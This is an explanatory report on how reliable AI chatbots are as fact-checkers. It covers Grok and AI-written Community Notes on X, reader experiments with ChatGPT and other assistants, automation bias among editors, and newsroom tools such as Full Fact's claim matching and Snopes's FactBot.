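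Even rare errors are likely to show up over ten weeks. If a chatbot has the same probability *p* of answering a question correctly each day, and the days are independent, then

probability of a correct answer on all 70 days = *p*^70

For *p* = 0.99 this is about 0.49, so a chatbot that is right 99 percent of the time would have about an even chance of giving at least one wrong answer. A researcher who asked the question once would almost certainly record a success, and nothing would warn a reader who got a wrong answer.

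AI companies have also begun to measure this. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a benchmark from November 24, 2026 that tests whether models answer 544 simple, everyday prompts correctly every time instead of once. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a rival company's model had the best score, 92.4 percent. News claims are often harder than these prompts, so day-to-day variation is unlikely to have disappeared from fact-checking.

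Asking a chatbot the same question several times helps only with some errors. Suppose a user asks three times and takes the majority answer, and the chatbot's errors are independent. If the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right just 35 percent of the time, and the user will probably feel more confident. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the wrong date for the "Unite the Kingdom" march both before and after publication, and a third attempt might easily have produced the same date.

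Consistency also has to be judged together with timeliness. A model can be consistent but wrong if it gives last year's benefit rate every day for ten weeks, while a correct model would change its answer on the day the rate changes. Conflicting answers are a useful sign that a claim needs more work, but editors still need to check the source when the answers match.

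## Automated fact-checking on X, with and without human raters

On the social media platform X, formerly Twitter, AI checks claims publicly through two systems with very different rules. Anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and xAI's chatbot Grok publishes an answer that nobody has reviewed. In Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections with sources, and a note appears under a post only after other volunteers have rated it helpful. Since September 2025, X has also accepted notes written by AI, but people still rate them. Human rating takes hours and leaves most questioned posts without a note. It stops some false notes, but raters judge whether a note is helpful, and nobody has to establish that it is correct.

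### How X decides which notes to show

Raters mark a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. X doesn't simply average these ratings, because a large group with the same politics could then push through any note it liked. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an American think tank's analysis of X's public data, explains that the software looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and roughly speaking it breaks every rating down into a sum:

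rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If only right-leaning raters like a note, the last term accounts for their approval and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises if raters on both sides like the note, because slant can't explain their ratings. X displays the note once the score passes a threshold.

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues from X's Community Notes team report that a note effectively needs ten ratings before X will display it and five before X will reject it. Most notes never get enough ratings for a decision.

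### Speed and coverage

*Fact-check?* compared the two systems on the same posts. The researchers took a 10 percent random sample of requests containing phrases such as "is this true" that were sent to the public Grok bot in January and February 2026. They kept the 29,294 posts that were still online and were not replies, then looked up every note on them in X's data release of October 1.

Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Nobody had written a note on 84.4 percent of the posts, and X displayed a note on only 3.3 percent. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, though 83 percent appeared within a day. Where a post had any note, the first draft typically came half an hour after the first question, so most of the wait was probably for ratings.

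Accurate posts don't need a note, but even among posts that Grok judged false, only 26 percent had one and only 7 percent had one on display. In the fifth of posts with the most likes, 34 percent had a note, compared with about 1 percent in the fifth with the fewest.

Grok replies only when a user asks, so its 59-second response time is counted from the request. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with the bot from March to May 2025, when its median response took nearly three minutes. The median verification request came six hours after the post went up, and the median first helpful note came 21 hours after. Grok was therefore typically about 15 hours ahead, but few people saw its answers. The median reply had 44 views, whereas everyone who sees a post also sees the note under it.

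### Accurate posts that people doubt

Of the posts for which the researchers recovered an answer, Grok rated 40.0 percent true, 37.9 percent false and 20.0 percent mixed, and gave no verdict on the rest. Of the posts it rated either true or false, 51.4 percent were rated true.

Random guessing would also have rated about half the posts true, so this figure doesn't show whether Grok's verdicts were accurate. As an outside check, the researchers had a search model from Perplexity judge a sample of 600 questioned posts without seeing Grok's answers. When it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. That is much better than chance, although two models that search the same web can make the same mistakes.

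Whether half the posts were really true depends less on how many errors Grok made than on whether they ran in both directions:

share called true = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*

Here *t* is the real share of true posts, *a* is the share of true posts that Grok called true, and *b* is the share of false posts that it called true. If Grok judged 80 percent of both true and false posts correctly, *t* would be 52 percent. If it judged 90 percent of the true posts correctly but called 30 percent of the false ones true, *t* would be 36 percent. The comparison with Perplexity suggests that Grok's errors were fairly balanced. The researchers used that comparison to adjust the result, counting each question separately, and arrived at 50.2 percent.

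Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm claims. Wisconsin Watch, an American newsroom that answers readers' questions with a yes or no, is an exception, and 73.7 percent of its checks in one large database ended in "true". Community Notes contributors also try to confirm accurate posts. They wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts in the sample, and 60.6 percent of ratings on these notes marked them helpful, compared with 50.0 percent for critical notes. X displayed none of them beneath the posts because its rules allow only notes that call a post misleading to appear there.

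Grok therefore fills a real gap, which tests built on fact-checkers' archives or known propaganda barely cover. A chatbot that rejected everything X users asked about would be wrong about half the time. However, Grok's confirmations are hard to check because only 30 percent of its answers named a source or gave a link, and 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches.

### Grok's agreement with fact-checkers and with Perplexity

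Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected nearly 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to the Grok and Perplexity bots between February and September 2025. They compared the bots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time.

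By September 2026 the team had enlarged the comparison to 188 posts, each labelled true, false or uncertain. In *Fact-check?*, Grok-3 agreed with a hired fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the three fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. The gap had shrunk from nearly ten percentage points to less than two, partly because the fact-checkers agreed less often on the larger set.

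A bot's rate of agreement with fact-checkers doesn't show that it is as reliable as they are, because the rate counts every disagreement equally. Two professionals usually disagree about claims that are half right, while a bot may disagree with them because it has placed a video in the wrong country.

The two bots had similar scores but often gave different answers. They agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated and gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6 percent. For the rest, at least one verdict was uncertain. Excluding those posts raises agreement to at most 79 percent, close to the rate in the check on 600 posts.

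Renault and colleagues also found that Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through the developer interface than as the public bot. OpenAI and Google had also distinguished between developer and public versions when they objected to Full Fact's test, but in Grok's case the public version did worse.

Wars are particularly hard for Grok to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting answers in the first days of the conflict. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that in the 2026 war Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly by citing professionals, including the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh. Images also caused most of Grok's errors in Full Fact's test. In March 2026, Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, advised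 its readers not to trust Grok on any single fast-moving story or conflict image, even though Grok's answers may be right more often than wrong overall.

### The growth of AI-written notes

In the autumn of 2025, AI programs were still minor contributors to Community Notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identified eight, which together wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. This changed quickly, according to later counts.

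| Period | AI-written share of displayed notes | Count by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | about 18% | Indicator |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3% (eight accounts) | Indicator |
| June 2 to 29, 2026 | 52% (X's own program alone) | Miller and colleagues |

In May, Indicator described the people behind the bots as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. But in June, X's own program, the Community Writer, alone produced more than half of displayed notes. It drafts them with Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok that X trained for the task. The program uses the same public interface as outside developers, and volunteers rate its notes like any others. Still, on many posts the same company's models now both answer the reader's question and draft the correction.

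The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Its models research those posts and write drafts, and several filters discard the weaker ones. After submitting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and withdraws the note if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Withdrawing these notes early saves volunteers' time. The program's notes received 22 percent of all ratings but made up 52 percent of displayed notes.

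Miller and colleagues report that X was displaying 86 percent more notes a day by September 2026 than before it admitted AI writers. They also found that 42 percent of posts with a helpful note had no human-written note, and infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may be right, but some of those people might have written a note a few hours later if the AI had not written one first. AI writers don't seem to have driven people away, at least until March 2026, since R Street found that human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month.

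### A three-month field test

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X from November 1, 2025 to January 31, 2026. X supplied posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to look for sources across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then decided whether to write a note. It skipped 29 percent of posts as unlikely to strike readers as misleading and another 7 percent for lack of evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and software checked their length, links and whether they addressed the claim without giving opinions. Notes that passed these checks went straight to X with a label identifying them as AI-written.

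The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

By the simplest measure, the share of notes that X displayed, humans did better than the AI, with 18.0 percent against 13.1 percent. But the AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so people usually wrote theirs first, and their notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI's. X's formula also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

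R Street found the opposite across the whole platform, where X displayed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human ones. The human total included notes that vouched for a post, which made up 17.6 percent of human notes and are never displayed. Without them, the human rate would be about 10.8 percent. People can also write about obscure posts that few raters see, while the AI writers get posts that users have already flagged.

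To get round the difference in timing, Li and Bakker analysed the individual ratings, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters | Advantage of AI notes over human notes |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.012 |

The paper describes the AI notes as more popular across the political spectrum. That holds for all three groups, but the lead among right-leaning raters is about one point in a hundred and is probably too small to distinguish from zero. The main statistical model uses each rater's exact viewpoint, *f*, which is negative on the left and positive on the right:

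advantage of AI notes = 0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²

The predicted advantage of AI notes over human notes is highest slightly left of centre and reaches zero at about *f* = 0.55, so the model predicts that strongly right-leaning raters prefer human notes. A fitted curve is least reliable at its ends, but the AI notes clearly appealed most to the centre and the moderate left.

In a second analysis, Li and Bakker recalculated the helpfulness scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. A slightly larger share of the AI notes would also have qualified for display, but that difference could be due to chance. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71 percent of the time. They rated the AI note higher in 15.8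 percent of cases and the human note higher in 13.2 percent. The AI notes' advantage seems real but small. It was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

### Helpful notes and correct notes

Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. The first row below covers favourable ratings, and the other rows cover unfavourable ones. "Somewhat helpful" ratings are counted in both groups.

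| Reason given | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Raters noticed that the AI's notes were calmer in tone and tended to correct jokes as if they were serious claims. They called the AI's notes incorrect about as often as human ones (the difference is well within chance), but these ratings only reflect errors that raters spotted or thought they had spotted. Li and Bakker did not compare the notes with independent fact-checks.

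A volunteer who doesn't open the link can judge a note's tone and the reputation of the site it cites, but not whether the page supports the note. The AI cited sites with better reliability ratings than the human writers did, but in Google's AI Overviews, a site's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the text. A note could therefore get a figure wrong in neutral prose, link to Reuters and win approval from both sides.

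Some evidence suggests that the notes X displays are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines, which found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. But the study predates X's admission of AI writers and covers a subject with plenty of official sources. X has since trained the Community Writer on notes that raters found helpful, and one of its filters predicts what they will find helpful next. If raters tend to overlook a certain kind of error, this training won't remove it. Another filter compares the pictures in a post with those on the cited page, which is much closer to what a fact-checker does.

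An October 2025 case shows how raters can keep a false note from being displayed. After MSNBC posted a clip of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston, an AI writer with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated the new footage to 2017. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that this AI writer had published more notes than anyone else that autumn. X never displayed the note, but contributors can see drafts. According to CJR, screenshots of this draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them.

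That's Nonsense reports in *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* that Grok made the same mistake and took two days to correct it. The site suspects that Grok had relied on the proposed note. A reverse image search would have found no copy of the footage from before October 2025.

CJR also found that raters had blocked bot-written notes that seemed not to account for Donald Trump being president again. Almost any rater would catch that error at once, but a wrong number from an unfamiliar report is much harder to notice.

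X has tried giving volunteers a larger role. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some "collaborative notes" that contributors can rate and suggest changes to. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined all of them up to May 5 in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Revision made the notes more helpful, yet only 1.8 percent were displayed, compared with 14.1 percent of notes by AI alone and 9.0 percent of notes by people alone. The median collaborative note had only five raters, and 48.8 percent of the suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable claim. Most of the posts had attracted no other notes, so they may have been harder or less interesting for raters. But a system that needs people to read, research and return for each new version will quickly run short of volunteers.

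### How far the findings apply to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

The findings about people are probably the most applicable to other chatbots. Their users also ask about stories that turn out to be true, and human review would be slower than an instant answer on any platform. The proportions may differ, since people who publicly question a post on X are not typical of people who paste headlines into ChatGPT.

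Grok's error rates are a poor guide to the other products. Some of its failures were specific to it, such as the unsolicited claims about "white genocide" that DW reported in May 2025. Grok also made far more errors than ChatGPT or any of the Gemini models in Full Fact's test. Even the Perplexity bot, whose agreement score was nearly the same as Grok's, often reached a different verdict on the same post.

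The field test is somewhat more relevant to ChatGPT, because an OpenAI model chose which notes to write and worded them. But Grok found the evidence, and the program could skip posts when it had too little evidence, whereas ChatGPT usually answers whatever a user asks. None of these studies gives separate results for Copilot or Gemini. All three products normally answer in private, so other people can't see a mistake and object to it, as they can when Grok gets something wrong on X.

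## How people use a chatbot's verdict

In a private chat, only the person who asked can catch a mistake. Experiments suggest that ordinary readers often miss it. In a 2026 study, wrong verdicts on true headlines changed people's trust about as much as right ones did. Researchers have rarely tested whether journalists do better.

### ChatGPT's labels on 40 headlines

The best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used ChatGPT 3.5 in early 2023, apparently the public product without web search. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (*PNAS*, December 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real-world political headlines, half true and half false. They registered their main predictions in advance. DeVerna also led the later test on PolitiFact claims.

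About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Each half contained four groups. A control group saw only the headlines, another group saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, and a third could click a button to reveal the answer. The fourth group saw fact-checks written by a person.

ChatGPT gave one answer per headline, which the researchers sorted into three labels.

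| ChatGPT's answer | True headlines (20) | False headlines (20) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

It therefore identified 90 percent of the false headlines but only 15 percent of the true ones. A reanalysis in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which counts "unsure" as wrong, puts the chatbot's overall accuracy at 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for calling every headline false.

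To see whether the answers helped, DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

For the people asked about sharing, the measure used the shares they were willing to post. The table shows the difference from the control group in percentage points.

| Group | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
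| ChatGPT's answer always shown | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT's answer on request | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Human-written fact-check | +18.1 | +9.0 |

None of the four ChatGPT results differed significantly from zero. When the answer was always shown, the 95 percent interval for belief ran from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 0.9, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from these answers.

The harm came from the headlines ChatGPT got wrong or could not judge. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1. A typical "unsure" answer said that the story was possible but that ChatGPT had no information on it, which some readers may have taken as mild support. Weighted by the number of headlines, these two effects lowered discernment by

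(4/20) × 12.8 + (2/20) × 9.1 ≈ 3.5 points

That accounts for most of the 4.5-point loss. "Unsure" answers made people 9.8 points more willing to share the two false headlines. Correct "true" labels made them 11.1 points more willing to share three true ones. With so few headlines in each category, the effects could be quite different for other stories.

The human fact-checks worked much better, but this wasn't a fair comparison of people and machines. DeVerna wrote them, and every one was correct, opened with a plain verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers added this group in 2024 at reviewers' request, so they compared it with a control group from a year earlier. Participants didn't know a person had written the checks, so greater trust in people can't explain the result.

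Nearly all of the gain from the human checks came from true headlines, where belief rose by 15.6 points. Belief in false headlines hardly changed even though the checks were clear and correct, perhaps because many readers already doubted those headlines. ChatGPT correctly judged 90 percent of false headlines but rarely confirmed the true ones, where readers needed help.

People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers were about 29 points more likely to believe a headline it had correctly labelled false when they looked at the answer than when they did not. They probably looked up stories they already found plausible and then ignored the answer, so the gap does not mean that reading "false" made them believe a story. DeVerna suggested something similar in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), and noted that the model was outdated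 and that participants saw only one response from it.

The ChatGPT name probably wasn't what put readers off. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew AI had been involved. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) found that AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, though mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both.

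### Chatbots that lean left or right

Newer chatbots change readers' minds far more. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent ...* (He, Horne and Nevo, July 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-5.1, using the developer interface and live web search. One searched only left-leaning outlets and was instructed to express left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles. Both also had to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible.

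Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each one with a chatbot, then rated it again. In the first experiment, 412 people used each chatbot for four headlines. In the second, 293 people picked one chatbot and used it for all eight. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Assigned both chatbots | Chose one chatbot |
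|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbots judged 80 to 91 percent of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true, so they helped participants overall. But when a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when a chatbot correctly called a true headline true. On average, participants followed these errors even though they had links available and could ask as many questions as they liked. They were less swayed when a chatbot called a false headline true.

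Suppose a chatbot always gives a definite verdict and is right on a share *a* of true headlines. Using the figures from the first experiment, the average change in trust in those headlines is

0.93*a* − 0.96(1 − *a*)

This is zero when *a* is about 0.51, and below that accuracy the chatbot makes readers trust true news less. At 88 percent accuracy, their trust rises by about 0.70 points. The calculation assumes that people would follow an unreliable chatbot as readily as a good one. They might learn to distrust it, but a reader who asks only occasionally would have little chance to notice that it is unreliable.

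The chatbot's politics mattered little. The distance people perceived between their own politics and the chatbot's had no significant effect for false headlines. But for true headlines that favoured the other side, confirmation from a chatbot that people saw as politically distant raised trust less than confirmation from a more moderate one. When people could choose, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

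He and colleagues give three likely reasons why their chatbots helped when ChatGPT had not in 2023. Their chatbots were set up for fact-checking and had web search, the headlines were all recent, and people could hold a conversation instead of reading a fixed answer. The verdicts were also much more accurate. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so being asked again might have changed some ratings, but that wouldn't explain why trust rose or fell with the verdict.

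"Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines and, in the first experiment, in true ones too. ChatGPT's "unsure" answers, by contrast, had raised belief in false headlines. Readers can therefore take the lack of a clear verdict as a sign that a story is true or that it is false. A chatbot that can't verify a story should at least explain that this is not evidence against the story.

### Ten days without the assistant

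*Althea* tests what people have learned from a chatbot once they can no longer use it. Althea is a fact-checking assistant that researchers in Singapore built on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It searches the web and looks up existing fact-checks. The experiment, with 961 Americans, compared people who used one of two versions of Althea with two groups that had no assistant.

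- **Summary** gave a verdict with the evidence and sources behind it.
- **Exploratory** guided people through the source, earlier fact-checks, evidence and opposing views, and asked for their opinion along the way.
- **Self-search** asked people to check the claim themselves with whatever websites or tools they normally used.
- **Random News** showed people unrelated articles.

About ten days later, 601 participants returned and judged claims without Althea. For most groups, half of these claims were new.

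| Group | Accuracy in first session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Exploratory | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |
| Random News | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Both versions of Althea gave users a large immediate advantage, but on new claims they did no better than people who had read unrelated news. They had also forgotten or abandoned many of their correct answers about the original claims. Their confidence had fallen too, which is mildly reassuring, since people who stayed confident after losing their accuracy would be easier to mislead.

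The good result for Self-search needs more caution. The researchers recruited this group later rather than assigning it at random, and only 46 percent returned for the follow-up, compared with 67 to 75 percent of the other groups. When the researchers removed enough of its top scorers to offset the lower return rate, its average on new claims fell to between 63 and 67 percent, still ahead but no longer significantly so. The follow-up was online, so some people may have looked up the new claims, as the first session had encouraged them to do. The instructions for that session allowed any tool, so they could also have used a chatbot. *Althea* also cites research by Aslett and others in which searching online sometimes increased belief in false stories.

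A smaller month-long study at MIT, published by Rani and colleagues in 2026, supports the same conclusion about dependence. According to *Althea*, conversations with an AI immediately improved people's accuracy, but their unaided accuracy had declined four weeks later. Danry, one of the researchers, told MIT News that AIs that ask questions engage people in learning better than AIs that give answers. Althea's Exploratory version asked questions and did no better than the Summary version. However, it often showed people the Snopes rating, so it was a weak test of making them work out the answer.

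A reader who wants to know whether one story is true may not care about learning to fact-check. For that reader, 84 percent is clearly better than 73. But the experiment did not test whether people catch an assistant's mistakes, because Althea's overall verdict was right on all ten claims in the first session.

### Ten claims put to four other tools

After the experiment, the *Althea* researchers gave the same ten claims to ChatGPT (using GPT-5), Perplexity, ordinary Google Search and Google AI Mode, a chatbot-style search product based on Gemini. They included claims about insecticide-treated bed nets and Duolingo's apology for a lesson that called J.K. Rowling "mean".

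| Tool | Correct out of 10 | Wrong verdict | No clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althea | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Google AI Mode | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Perplexity | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Google Search | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Ten claims are too few to rank the tools. A tool that is right 75 percent of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts. All ten also came from collections of claims that fact-checkers had already judged, so the comparison has little bearing on new stories.

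Only one of the five misses was a plainly wrong verdict, when Perplexity accepted a hoax about a Chinese "pregnancy robot". Its other miss was an answer about whether the Obamas had sold a house on Martha's Vineyard to the businessman Les Wexner. Perplexity opened by calling the story "mostly true with some clarification" but ended by saying that the Obamas had only rented the house, not sold it. Someone who stopped after the first line would have missed the contradiction and believed the story.

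### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead them to act on bad advice or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. In fact-checking, a user might repeat a wrong verdict, or miss an invented quotation because the verdict above it looked right.

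People leave AI errors uncorrected partly to avoid effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Kern and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, as did people who liked AI. Checking a chatbot's answer tends to take longer than accepting it.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI checker that the Google DeepMind team built was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, and individual workers were right on 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3 percent of the time.

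The researchers then gave workers different kinds of help with those 280 sentences. When the assistant showed its label, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. When the assistant showed only search results and quoted evidence, it helped workers when it was right without hurting them when it was wrong.

As the workers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. Editors have more practice than online workers, so an assistant that helps beginners may not help editors, or may make them less accurate. However, Jain and colleagues did not test professionals, and checking one Gemini sentence is a narrower task than checking a news claim.

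### Journalists and other professionals

Few experiments have measured how often journalists or fact-checkers catch an AI system's mistakes. *Autonomation, Not Automation* (2022) examines European fact-checkers' work and needs, and describes scepticism about automating the whole process. But people who distrust automation may still miss an error late in a shift.

The closest experiment with journalists involved a deepfake detector, not a chatbot. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes role-playing sessions in which 24 American journalists had to decide whether videos in invented breaking stories were genuine. Most first tried familiar methods, such as contacting established sources, and used the detector when they got stuck or ran short of time. A few relied on it too much, especially when it agreed with their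 first impression. The sample was small, so the study gives little idea of how common this is.

At the American newspaper group McClatchy, journalists check copy that an AI system has produced from their reporting. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that they missed a mistake in one article, and the line was removed after publication. McClatchy said its journalists had reviewed the story and confirmed it was factual, and that an editor later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Reporters who had written the story themselves would probably have known which witness it was, but when they check a machine's version, they have to notice that something has changed.

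Results from lay readers may not apply to editors, who would probably catch more errors. Participants in these experiments lose nothing if they believe a false headline, whereas an editor may have to print a correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies with how accountable people are, as well as with the task and the interface. Editors also have experience of hoaxes, and they can call the person quoted or send a reporter.

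Editors work to deadlines and often ask about claims that nobody has checked yet. If the tool is usually right, they may gradually stop opening its links. Expertise alone doesn't prevent this. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as either a person's or an AI's. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought it came from AI. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that the experiment tested the usual reassurance that "a human will check its work".

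Grading is different from fact-checking, but a harsh mark is somewhat like a chatbot calling a true claim "false". In the study by He and colleagues, that kind of wrong verdict influenced readers the most.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. The reviewers accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. However, they had specific requirements to check, while an editor with a new video may have no document to check it against.

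For a newsroom, the risk depends on both the chatbot and the editor:

share of answers whose error gets past the editor = *e* × *m*

Here *e* is the share of answers with an error, and *m* is the share of those errors that the editor misses. If 20 percent of answers contain an error and the editor misses half of them, 10 percent of all answers get through with an error. If the editor misses one in ten, 2 percent do. The chatbot audits estimate *e*, but there is hardly any evidence about *m* for journalists. A newsroom could estimate it by planting known errors in chatbot answers during a training exercise, with normal deadlines and access to phones, and counting how many its editors miss.

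## Which parts of newsroom verification can do without an editor

How much it matters when an editor misses an error depends on where the newsroom uses AI. In 2025 and 2026, fact-checking organisations used software to find claims and match them to earlier checks, while people chose what to investigate, gave the verdict and approved the article. The main exception is a chatbot that answers readers directly from an archive of finished fact-checks. Several newsrooms also published AI output that nobody had checked properly, often against their own rules.

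### Finding claims and matching them to earlier checks

Full Fact's software collects text from newspapers, broadcasts, podcasts, social media and Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. It processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), one model sorts articles into 17 topics, which it learned from 10,000 labelled examples, and other models pick out each claim and its speaker. The software also removes predictions, which nobody can check yet. Full Fact reports that this labelling cuts hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands. Reading even 10,000 claims at ten seconds each would take nearly 28 hours, so the software also ranks them by how likely they are to be worth investigating.

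Newer versions estimate how much harm a claim could do. *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025) describes a score based on how wrong the claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it. Full Fact's AI team wrote in February 2025 that it never asks a model "Is this claim true?", but scoring how wrong a claim is comes close to asking that. But the score only affects the order of a queue, and a fact-checker who opens a badly scored claim can see the mistake.

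Claims that the software misses can be hard to notice. Full Fact's descriptions of the software give the volume it processes but not the share of important claims it overlooks. Staff still follow the news themselves, so they have some chance of finding those claims. A newsroom that stopped doing this would save time but lose its main check on how the software ranks claims.

The software also compares new sentences with claims Full Fact has already checked. An early version relied on embeddings, as DeVerna and colleagues did to search PolitiFact's archive, but it often confused claims about different people or places, such as "Waiting lists in Wales have doubled" and "Waiting lists in England have doubled". Full Fact's engineers added a component that recognises names and trained another model to predict whether two claims matched. More recently they brought in a generative model, which needs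 fewer examples and so is easier to adapt to new languages. When the software finds a repeated claim, it alerts a fact-checker, who may ask the politician or newspaper for a correction. A false match wastes only a few minutes if someone compares the two claims before writing to anyone.

Snopes's FactBot, launched in 2024, answers readers' questions without an editor approving each answer. Cal Poly DxHub, the Californian university centre that built it, describes the original design in *Snopes.com integrates a generative AI FactBot to improve user interactions*. The system turns a reader's question into an embedding and searches the Snopes archive for similar articles, which editors approved before publication. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a short answer from them. If the archive holds too little, the reader gets a message saying so, and the system records the question for Snopes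 staff, who can look through these questions for subjects to cover.

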